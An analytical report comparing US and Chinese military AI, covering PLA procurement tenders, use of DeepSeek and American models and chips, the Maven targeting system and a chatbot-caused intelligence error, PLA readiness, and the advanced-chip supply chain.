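Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about 26 percent of the money. State-owned companies won about 63 percent of it. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor won 20. Military-civil fusion has therefore brought in many new suppliers of small projects, while the old defence industry keeps the large ones. Prices are missing most often for universities and research institutes, so their share of the money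 is probably understated.

Vendors classed as nontraditional can still have state ties. The vendor with 20 contracts, iFlytek Digital, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped the Chinese government build a voice-monitoring system. iFlytek executives benefit from iFlytek Digital's current ownership. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone called the TB-001, also counts as nontraditional, though its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it. The sale is notable because companies outside the state sector have rarely supplied the PLA with a complete weapon system. The Rocket Force has since flown the drone around Japan and Taiwan.

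McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, compared with 63 percent for state-owned companies, which suggests that small firms can compete. But each notice lists only the three strongest bidders. Lower-ranked bids aren't counted, so the true success rate of small companies may be a good deal lower.

Some of the sellers are universities with foreign partners. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven. Datenna found that Xi'an Jiaotong University had won 82 of 114 bids in a field Datenna calls intelligent combat, and that the university was not on any blacklist. Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in CSET's data are also not under US sanctions.

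The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (McFaul and colleagues give 16 percent). The contracts with prices total $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year. That is about a sixth of the $1.6 billion a year that Georgetown researchers estimated for 2020. The PLA probably did not cut its AI purchases by five sixths while its leaders were demanding more AI. More likely, the researchers counted differently or less of the spending is now public. According to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, an article on Haver's findings from June 2025, China had tightened control over such information in the previous two years. If that continues, a fall in the number of published tenders could mean more secrecy, less buying or both.

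### DeepSeek in tenders and patents

The clearest case of civilian AI moving into the armed forces is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models became famous in early 2025. The models are open-weight, so the PLA can use them without the company's help. By the end of February 2025, military procurement records showed contractors offering the technology.

Cheung and Lau found dozens of tenders over six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around processors and AI chips from China's Huawei. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and found a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. The two reviews overlap because Jamestown, which published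 Cheung and Lau's findings, gave them to Reuters before publication. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET article by McFaul and Bresnick, describes what some units wanted the models to do. In August 2025 one asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek in the command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".

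Reuters found a patent application from Beihang University, which works closely with the Chinese military, for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not confirm this. The summary of the work gives only the speed of the assessments and not their quality, so the comparison is weak evidence that the system would be useful to a commander.

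Some of the strongest doubts about DeepSeek come from inside the Chinese military. Cheung and Lau quote PLA researchers who like DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and runs on Chinese chips. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, however, judged the company's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms, and found that its V3 model sometimes produced unstable results, such as assigning targets too aggressively. In their evaluations, defence institutes complained of small test samples and of results that researchers could not reproduce when the network was under strain. The PLA would have little reason to publish such criticism if it were simply issuing DeepSeek to its troops, so it still seems to be testing the models.

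### American chips in Chinese tenders

Tenders also name hardware. McFaul and Bresnick describe three requests in detail:

- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fall under the US export controls. The laboratory wanted them for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.
- In July 2025 another request was for a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company designed for the Chinese market, to run simulations.
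- In July 2024 a unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, with a supplier who could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. The unit would be renting access to American hardware and would not have to own any.

These are small quantities. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips, so the laboratory wanted the equivalent of two servers. That is enough to run the models it named and adapt them to its own data, but developers train leading models on many thousands of chips. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, so 10 million core hours equal about 1,140 cores running continuously for a year, which is modest for a supercomputer centre.

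McFaul and Bresnick write that these are a few of hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They say they cannot tell from their data how many such chips the PLA uses. Many of the tenders they read require Chinese technology. They wrote the article to argue for tighter controls, two days before a US House committee was due to discuss bills on the subject.

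Reuters also examined patent applications. Over two years, academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at seven universities with close defence ties filed 35 applications that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the Rocket Force's engineering university applied for a patent on software that finds targets in satellite or aerial images, and said it had trained the software on A100s. The applications don't show when the chips reached China. Some may have arrived before Washington banned their export in September 2022, and a patent can describe work from several years earlier.

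Datenna reports no significant fall in the PLA's purchases of AI chips after the 2022 controls. The tenders it cites mention "TPU, NPU, and AI accelerators", which are broad categories of processor that include Chinese-made chips. Steady demand for AI chips therefore doesn't show that the PLA was still getting American ones.

An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters that reselling small numbers of old chips "doesn't enable anything new", and that China has enough chips of its own for all its military needs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The tenders are good evidence that some PLA units want American chips, but they do not show that the PLA depends on them or that more computing power would make it a stronger force.

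### American models in Chinese military papers

Chinese military researchers have also used American AI software. In June 2024 six researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a model called ChatBIT, which they had built on Meta's open-weight model Llama. Pomfret and Pang report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Reuters) that the researchers adapted Llama with only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta forbids military use of Llama but can do little to stop anyone who has downloaded it. The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

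More recent work has relied on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The second model is usually smaller and can run on computers its owner controls. Developers everywhere use the technique on their own models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the subject, which NDTV republished in full as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Researchers from a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, and their own model could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3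 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

Not all of the 80 documents describe a Chinese weapon learning from an American model. Some are about shrinking models in general. The National University of Defense Technology, for example, used distillation to make an image-processing model small enough for a drone, so that it could keep navigating and finding targets when it lost contact with its operator. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science did something similar for target recognition in simulated naval operations. Reuters names no American model in either case. Summarising code and sorting social media posts are also very different tasks from choosing targets.

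Most of the papers came from Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, and Reuters checked them and added about two dozen. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) says he thinks distillation from Western models is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". Reuters and Cheung differ on what kind of unit did the GPT-3.5 work. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because all of that force's unit numbers start with 96. Since analysts disagree about what the unit does even after reading its paper, they should be cautious about claims of how it uses the model.

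Cheung also points out that Chinese journals publish one or two years after the work, so the papers describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung calls this a floor for what the Chinese military can do now. That is probably true of technical skill, since researchers seldom forget a method. The papers are weaker evidence of how much the PLA still relies on American models, because Chinese alternatives have improved greatly since then. Some PLA researchers now see a danger to their own side. In January 2026 a group at the Army Engineering University published a paper on how an adversary could copy a model just by studying its answers, and proposed ways to hide the information those answers reveal.

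## What has been fielded, exercised and used

Tenders and patents are evidence of what somebody wanted or designed. Evidence of what soldiers can do with AI has to come from the equipment itself, and it varies in strength. A rough scale helps to sort it:

- **Displayed:** the public has seen the system in a parade, a film or a trade show. It may be a mock-up.
- **Tested:** its developers have run it under conditions they chose.
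- **Exercised:** troops have trained with it, often to a script.
- **Fielded:** units hold it and can use it on an ordinary day.
- **Used in combat:** troops have used it against an enemy.

A system that soldiers use in war can still work badly. A grade is also only as reliable as the people who report it, and for China most of them work for the state.

### Maven, from sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System has the strongest public record of any military AI in either country. Maven's first tools labelled objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine officer on the team, wanted a single digital map of the battlefield with AI built into it. The armed services already had many such maps, and his plan was controversial within the team. The resulting software is now a product of Palantir,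 an American data company.

Maven collects images and signals from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications. Computer vision software searches the images and marks anything that resembles a launcher, a tank or a ship. The marks appear on a map beside other reports about the same place, so an analyst can check whether a radio signal is coming from the vehicle in the picture. An analyst who accepts a mark nominates the object as a target. The software then suggests which aircraft or missile battery could attack it, based on distance, fuel and weapons, and a commander approves or refuses. After a strike, staff use new images to judge the damage.

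Some of the best figures on Maven's performance come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop it in a series of exercises. Emelia Probasco, who later led CSET's study of Chinese tenders, reported in 2024 that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The same year Manson reported for Bloomberg that one targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. However, the software was less accurate than people in 2024 and still depended on them to check its results. Human analysts recognised a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell below 30 percent in snow. These accuracy figures predate the models that now run inside Maven and are a poor guide to its present quality.

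The US military was using Maven in combat by early 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. American aircraft hit more than 85 targets there in one night. Moore said the software had also located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and that people checked every suggestion. Moore's account is good evidence that the system was in use, because it came on the record from an official responsible for it, but it is weaker evidence that the checks were thorough.

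The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved AI on a much larger scale. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. The court filings about Grok later confirmed that a commercial language model was running inside Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using AI to sift large amounts of data and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned whether such tools were safe or reliable enough to help choose targets.

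According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military overlooked a note that one of those targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

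It's unclear whether the software proposed the school as a target or the school came from an older list. Shanahan's account matters either way. If experienced targeting staff are scarce, the speed that makes Maven attractive also leaves them less time to check each target, weakening a safeguard that makes its use acceptable.

### Replicator and aircraft that fly with fighters

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. She said the programme was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Her statement is much clearer evidence of an American reaction to China than Hegseth's 2026 memo.

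Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands by its August 2025 deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported that some models were unreliable and others too expensive or too slow to build in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. It moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which it has since requested a huge 2027 budget. Replicator counts as fielded, but at perhaps a tenth of the promised scale. Outsiders can't be more exact because the Pentagon kept part of the list of systems secret.

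LUCAS, a drone that Replicator did not produce, has got further. Central Command used it in combat on the first day of the Iran war. It is a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed and costs about $35,000. It isn't clear how much AI its use involved, because a drone can fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch with little more than satellite navigation and an autopilot. Many of the machines in announcements about autonomous warfare may be that simple.

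The US Air Force also wants about 1,000 uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly beside its fighters. They would carry extra missiles or sensors so that fewer pilots are at risk. Two competing prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. On the public evidence, these aircraft are still being tested. Their software builds on earlier experiments. In 2023 an AI program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A but did not have to take over.

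### Generative AI for staff, and the Chinese ship

Chatbots spread through the American forces much faster than drones. The Pentagon opened its chatbot service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and soon added models from other companies. The service is certainly fielded, since anyone in the department can open it in a browser. Most of its uses are probably routine, such as summarising regulations and drafting letters.

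In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026), Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. A report had circulated among the forces that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* sets out CNN's account in more detail. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports and sent it out. Commanders treated it like any other report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military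 to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely, found that the content came from a chatbot, and stopped the operation, and the ship sailed on.

All of these articles rest on the same four anonymous sources, so the number of outlets adds nothing to the story's credibility. The news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) that Central Command had not immediately responded to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Still, four people described a specific sequence of events, so a complete invention is unlikely, and the episode probably happened roughly as CNN reported it.

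It is much less certain how close the incident came to disaster. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The sources described a plan to board the ship, not to sink it, although Engadget wrote of a near attack. An armed boarding of a Chinese merchant ship would certainly have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, which could have escalated if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

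People were involved at every stage of this case. An analyst asked the question, commanders ordered the preparations, and other officials stopped them. Human control worked in the end, but only after aircraft had taken off. The second use of AI probably did much of the harm, because commanders could not tell from the standard format that a chatbot had supplied the central fact. Lim fears the same effect from inflated unit reports in the PLA.

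CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common rules for catching AI mistakes in targeting. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". If that's right, a secure military chatbot protects secrets better than the public version but makes the same mistakes.

### The parade, Atlas and Jiutian

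In September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to accompany piloted jets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes them as the focus of an event usually associated with tanks and marching troops. Chinese officials said that all the equipment in the parade was in active service. That is often true of missiles and tanks, and foreign analysts can check it later against satellite images of bases. The claim is harder to confirm for the uncrewed systems. Analysts can estimate the size of a drone on a truck, and perhaps its range, but they can't see its software, and a remotely piloted drone can look exactly like one that picks its own targets.

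In November 2025 the PLA's air force published a film of the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, flying in formation with two kinds of crewed fighter, the J-20 and the J-16D. Formation flight is an achievement, but it's a small part of fighting together. The film doesn't show whether the drone received orders from the fighters, followed a preprogrammed route, or was flown by a pilot on the ground.

Atlas, made by China Electronics Technology Group, launches and controls swarms of small drones. Chinese state television showed it working in 2026 and said that one truck launches 48 drones and one command vehicle can control up to 96. The United States had trouble with this kind of control in its Replicator programme. Atlas probably faces an easier version of the problem, because its drones and software come from one maker. The demonstration was a test on ground its organisers had prepared, with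 nobody jamming the radio links or shooting back, and Atlas's makers had every reason to show it at its best.

Jiutian is a large uncrewed jet that can carry smaller drones and release them in the air. It appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2024 and first flew in December 2025. Chinese state media give it a take-off weight of 16 tonnes and a six-tonne payload. A first flight tests the airframe and engine, not the harder task of releasing dozens of drones and coordinating them. An aircraft of that size would be an easy target for modern air defences unless its drones had enough range to be released from a safe distance.

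### What the 2026 exercises add

The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers exercises as well as displays. It comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. According to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, a summary by Syria's state news agency, SANA, the commission found that the PLA's 2026 exercises included cooperation between crewed and uncrewed systems, AI that recognises targets and allocates fire among weapons, and decision support for commanders. The commission also listed Atlas, Jiutian and autonomous underwater vehicles among the systems China showed during the year.

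Fire allocation means deciding which weapon should attack which target. Maven does much the same, so the PLA has apparently moved from asking for such tools to training with them. The American commission's account is better evidence than a Chinese newspaper report, though perhaps only slightly, because foreign accounts of PLA training often draw on Chinese military media. It also omits how many units took part and whether the software chose well. The Pentagon's December 2025 report, as summarised by FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, also mentions that the PLA trains drones and other systems alongside human operators.

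The use of drones in Ukraine has also changed Chinese training. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from that war into training and equipment. Lee and Bondar reviewed more than 90 Chinese military and defence-industry publications, according to Freedom Bunker's *China Is Studying Ukraine’s Drone War To Prepare Its Military* (2026). Chinese analysts usually identify a new development within several months, but the PLA takes much longer to act on it.

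The dates of some exercises fit this account. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at their bases. By October Chinese troops were defending against a simulated attack by more than 20 drone operators. The Chinese navy added hostile drone boats to an exercise in August 2025 and held live-fire drills against them in April 2026. Lee and Bondar infer the link to Ukraine from the timing, since Chinese state media didn't mention one. The inference is reasonable, although by then any navy would have had reason to practise against drone boats.

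Some PLA soldiers may have learned directly from Russian troops. The Economist, citing anonymous people familiar with European intelligence, reported in July 2026 that PLA soldiers had trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, repeats the claim and adds that the Chinese navy and Russia's Pacific Fleet had practised defending against uncrewed attackers.

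Much of what the PLA is practising responds to a threat it saw in the war in Ukraine, although ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that the PLA had already invested heavily in AI-enabled uncrewed systems and swarms before that war. The United States and China would probably both want drone defences whatever the other did, so by Huntington's definition these defences are not part of an arms race.

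### Whether the PLA can use what it has

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. The title is a phrase Chinese leaders use for the complacency of an army that has not fought for a long time. China's last full-scale war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. *Peace Disease* draws on interviews with sailors, pilots, soldiers and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and other places, many of whom had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. It also uses primary and secondary documents, including translated Chinese ones.

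They find that China has improved almost across the board but could face serious weaknesses in a war:

- **Command:** a military commander and a political commissar share authority, which could slow decisions and cause confusion. The purges have also removed many operational commanders.
- **Distance:** the PLA has few overseas bases and limited air and sea transport, so it would struggle to sustain operations far from China.
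- **Submarines:** the navy has been slow to develop modern ways of detecting and countering them.
- **Joint operations:** cooperation among the services needs a change of culture that the reforms of the past decade have only begun.
- **Dynamic targeting:** the PLA could have trouble quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not in its plans.
- **Corruption:** it leads to defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records.

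AI plays only a small part in the study, but its list of weaknesses suggests where AI could help the PLA and where it could not. Maven is used mainly for dynamic targeting, and the PLA's tenders show that it wants software for the same job. Many of those tenders also concern submarine detection. The PLA seems to know about these two weaknesses and to be looking to AI to fix them. Software cannot provide overseas bases, though, and faster analysis helps less if a commander and a commissar still have to agree before anyone acts. False training certificates would add to the data problem that Lim describes.

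The interviews are valuable because the interviewees have watched the PLA at close range, but they did so in peacetime, mostly in encounters where nobody fired. They can judge how well a Chinese captain handles a ship and how a fighter pilot reacts to being followed. They are less able to judge what happens inside a Chinese command post, where most decision-support systems would run. Most of them also asked not to be named, so readers cannot tell which judgments rest on one encounter and which on dozens.

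Jones and colleagues say they looked for the PLA's weaknesses to balance studies that concentrate on China's strengths. They also write that any military, including that of the US, would face serious problems in a war with another major power. Their list of weaknesses therefore can't show that the PLA would do worse than US forces.

Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, similarly argues that the PLA's system of approvals gives commanders little reason to show initiative, and that the party seems to tolerate corruption in exchange for loyalty. The commission gives more weight to the PLA's progress. It concluded that the build-up continued steadily despite the purges and that operations around Taiwan grew in scale and sophistication in 2026, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*.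 Both views can be true, because the PLA can add ships, drones and exercises every year while it remains unclear how well its officers would command in combat.

### A combat record against a display record

| System | Country | Highest grade | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | United States | Used in combat | Named officials, court filings |
| LUCAS attack drone | United States | Used in combat, AI content unclear | Central Command |
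| Replicator drones | United States | Fielded, in hundreds | Pentagon, press reports |
| GenAI.mil | United States | Fielded | Pentagon |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | United States | Tested | Air Force, manufacturers |
| AI for fire allocation and decision support | China | Exercised | US congressional commission |
| GJ-11 flying with fighters | China | Tested | PLA film |
| Atlas | China | Tested | Chinese state television |
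| Jiutian | China | Tested | Chinese state media |
| Ground and underwater vehicles in the 2025 parade | China | Displayed | Parade, official statements |

The American systems rank higher, and part of that lead is real. Tired staff have used Maven with live data and under real deadlines, and an army learns things from that experience that it cannot learn in training. But the United States has been at war for most of the past 25 years and China has not, so even a Chinese system as good as Maven would have no combat record.

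The American record also comes from wars against weaker opponents. The militias in Iraq and Syria could do little to jam American communications, and Iran could do far less than the PLA. Maven depends on a steady flow of data from satellites, drones and networks, and the PLA's concept of system destruction warfare aims to cut those connections. The Iran war did not show how well Maven would work with half its sensors gone.

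Other countries have used Chinese-made drones in combat. The United Arab Emirates flew the Wing Loong in Libya, and Saudi Arabia flew Chinese drones in Yemen. Human pilots on the ground controlled those aircraft, so their record shows little about Chinese military AI, though it does show that China can build and sell reliable airframes.

The public record is as uneven on mistakes as it is on successes. Reporters learned about the ship, the school and the Replicator shortfall because people inside the American system talked to them or because the Pentagon had made a public promise. The PLA may have had similar failures in its exercises, but its newspaper would be unlikely to report them. This makes the United States look more accident-prone than China, though it may not be.

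China's lack of combat also deprives the PLA of data. The commission reports, in SANA's summary, that Chinese researchers see the shortage of realistic and varied data as an obstacle to improving perception and recognition in uncrewed systems. They think Russia's use of drones in Ukraine could provide useful information. American forces collect such data in every operation, including images of real targets through smoke and dust. The PLA has to simulate it or get it from someone else.

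## Who makes advanced chips and where each country depends on the other

Military AI needs chips as well as data. A leading Nvidia processor depends on American designers, Dutch machines, a Taiwanese manufacturer and memory that is mostly South Korean. China is trying to carry out every step domestically but trails in nearly all of them. The United States relies on Chinese minerals for many of its weapons.

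### How one chip gets made

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading AI chips but own no chip factories. Their engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and Chinese designers still depend on the same three suppliers. Nvidia also writes CUDA, the toolkit that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Programmers have written most AI software for CUDA, so a customer who switches to another brand has to adapt and retest a lot of code.

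A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer with light, a step called lithography. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use wavelengths of 193 to 248 nanometres and can't be converted into the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nanometres, according to a glossary from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. A DUV machine can print finer patterns than its wavelength suggests by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors.

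TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire says the US designs its chips at home and manufactures them largely in Taiwan. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest processor, Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reaches 113 million with its best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

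SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all high-bandwidth memory. In packaging, the last step, a manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of fine wires. TSMC does this for Nvidia. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms for decades, but TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging among the technologies that China can hardly get. Both may be right, since packaging an ordinary chip is much easier than joining large processors to stacked memory.

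### Huawei, Cambricon and SMIC's yields

In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" AI industry, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and its main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR went into mass production early in the year with slower memory, which Chinese companies can supply in quantity. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, which has faster memory, for the last quarter. The processor has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, at eight-bit arithmetic, which developers often use to run AI models.

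Cambricon is the best-known Chinese rival. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that the company planned to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and that only about one in five of the processors SMIC made for Cambricon's best models worked. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that both companies should greatly increase their share of Chinese AI servers. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But these shares can rise simply because Nvidia sells less in China.

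SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on a process called N+3, which it runs without EUV machines. Its main weakness is yield, the share of dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres as its example and assumes that 70 percent of these work. D is then about 0.0026, and only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. By the same formula, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18 to about 35 percent. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so these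 percentages are illustrations, but they give a plausible reason for Huawei's decision to shrink its dies.

SMIC could also make up for a poor yield by processing more wafers. It wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Its progress towards that target depends partly on imported machines. American Affairs expects Chinese toolmakers to face growing pressure to get their own equipment into commercial factories.

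Huawei is also held back by its software, CANN, which is years less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had more success with V4, which it worked with Huawei to adapt to Ascend chips. It released V4 in April 2026 and runs it on Ascend chips in its own data centres. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so V4 is better evidence that Ascend chips can run models for users than that they can replace Nvidia's chips in training.

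### The memory shortage

Memory currently limits Huawei's AI chip production more than processors do. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, shortly before US export controls on it took effect, and expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will need Chinese memory or smuggled supplies.

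Analysts disagree about how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China makes. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 240,000 Huawei Ascend chips with HBM from CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, and its smaller rival XMC. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the supplier of the memory it was shipping. If that report is right, Epoch AI's figure is probably too high. Removing all 240,000 chips would lower the estimate of Huawei's computing power for the year by about 14 percent, which would hardly change its position against Nvidia.

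### Estimates of the gap in compute

The US-China commission called the gap in compute "substantial" in its November 2026 report and attributed it largely to American export controls (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). It found that China still trails in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and Nvidia's CUDA software.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Compared with | Huawei's share | Method |
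|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s | Nvidia: 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s | Under 4% | Adds up the memory available for each type of Ascend chip |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4% | Assumes very high Chinese output on purpose |
| Institute for Progress | Equal to 62,000–160,000 of Nvidia's B300 | US production equal to 6.89 million B300s | 1–2% | Converts chips to B300s, gives a range |

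The estimates agree more closely on the ratio than on the number of chips. To show that Huawei would fall far behind even under generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed that the company would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now gives 800,000 as its central estimate for that year. But Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of the difference is probably because Epoch AI includes chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled foreign parts.

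Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That would average $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so the 320,000 chips of that type in its estimate would bring in more than half of the revenue, leaving under $5,000 for each of the others. Huawei may be making fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates, charging less for the 950DT, or earning more than it forecast.

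Two of the three estimates come from people arguing for a policy. The council's analysis argues for keeping export controls, and the Institute for Progress figures appear in June 2026 testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, that emphasizes China's trouble in producing chips. The estimates also omit Chinese designers other than Huawei. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80 percent of Chinese AI computing output, so all Chinese chips would equal about 1.1 million H100s, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. That comparison favors China because it leaves out AMD and the chips Google designs for itself.

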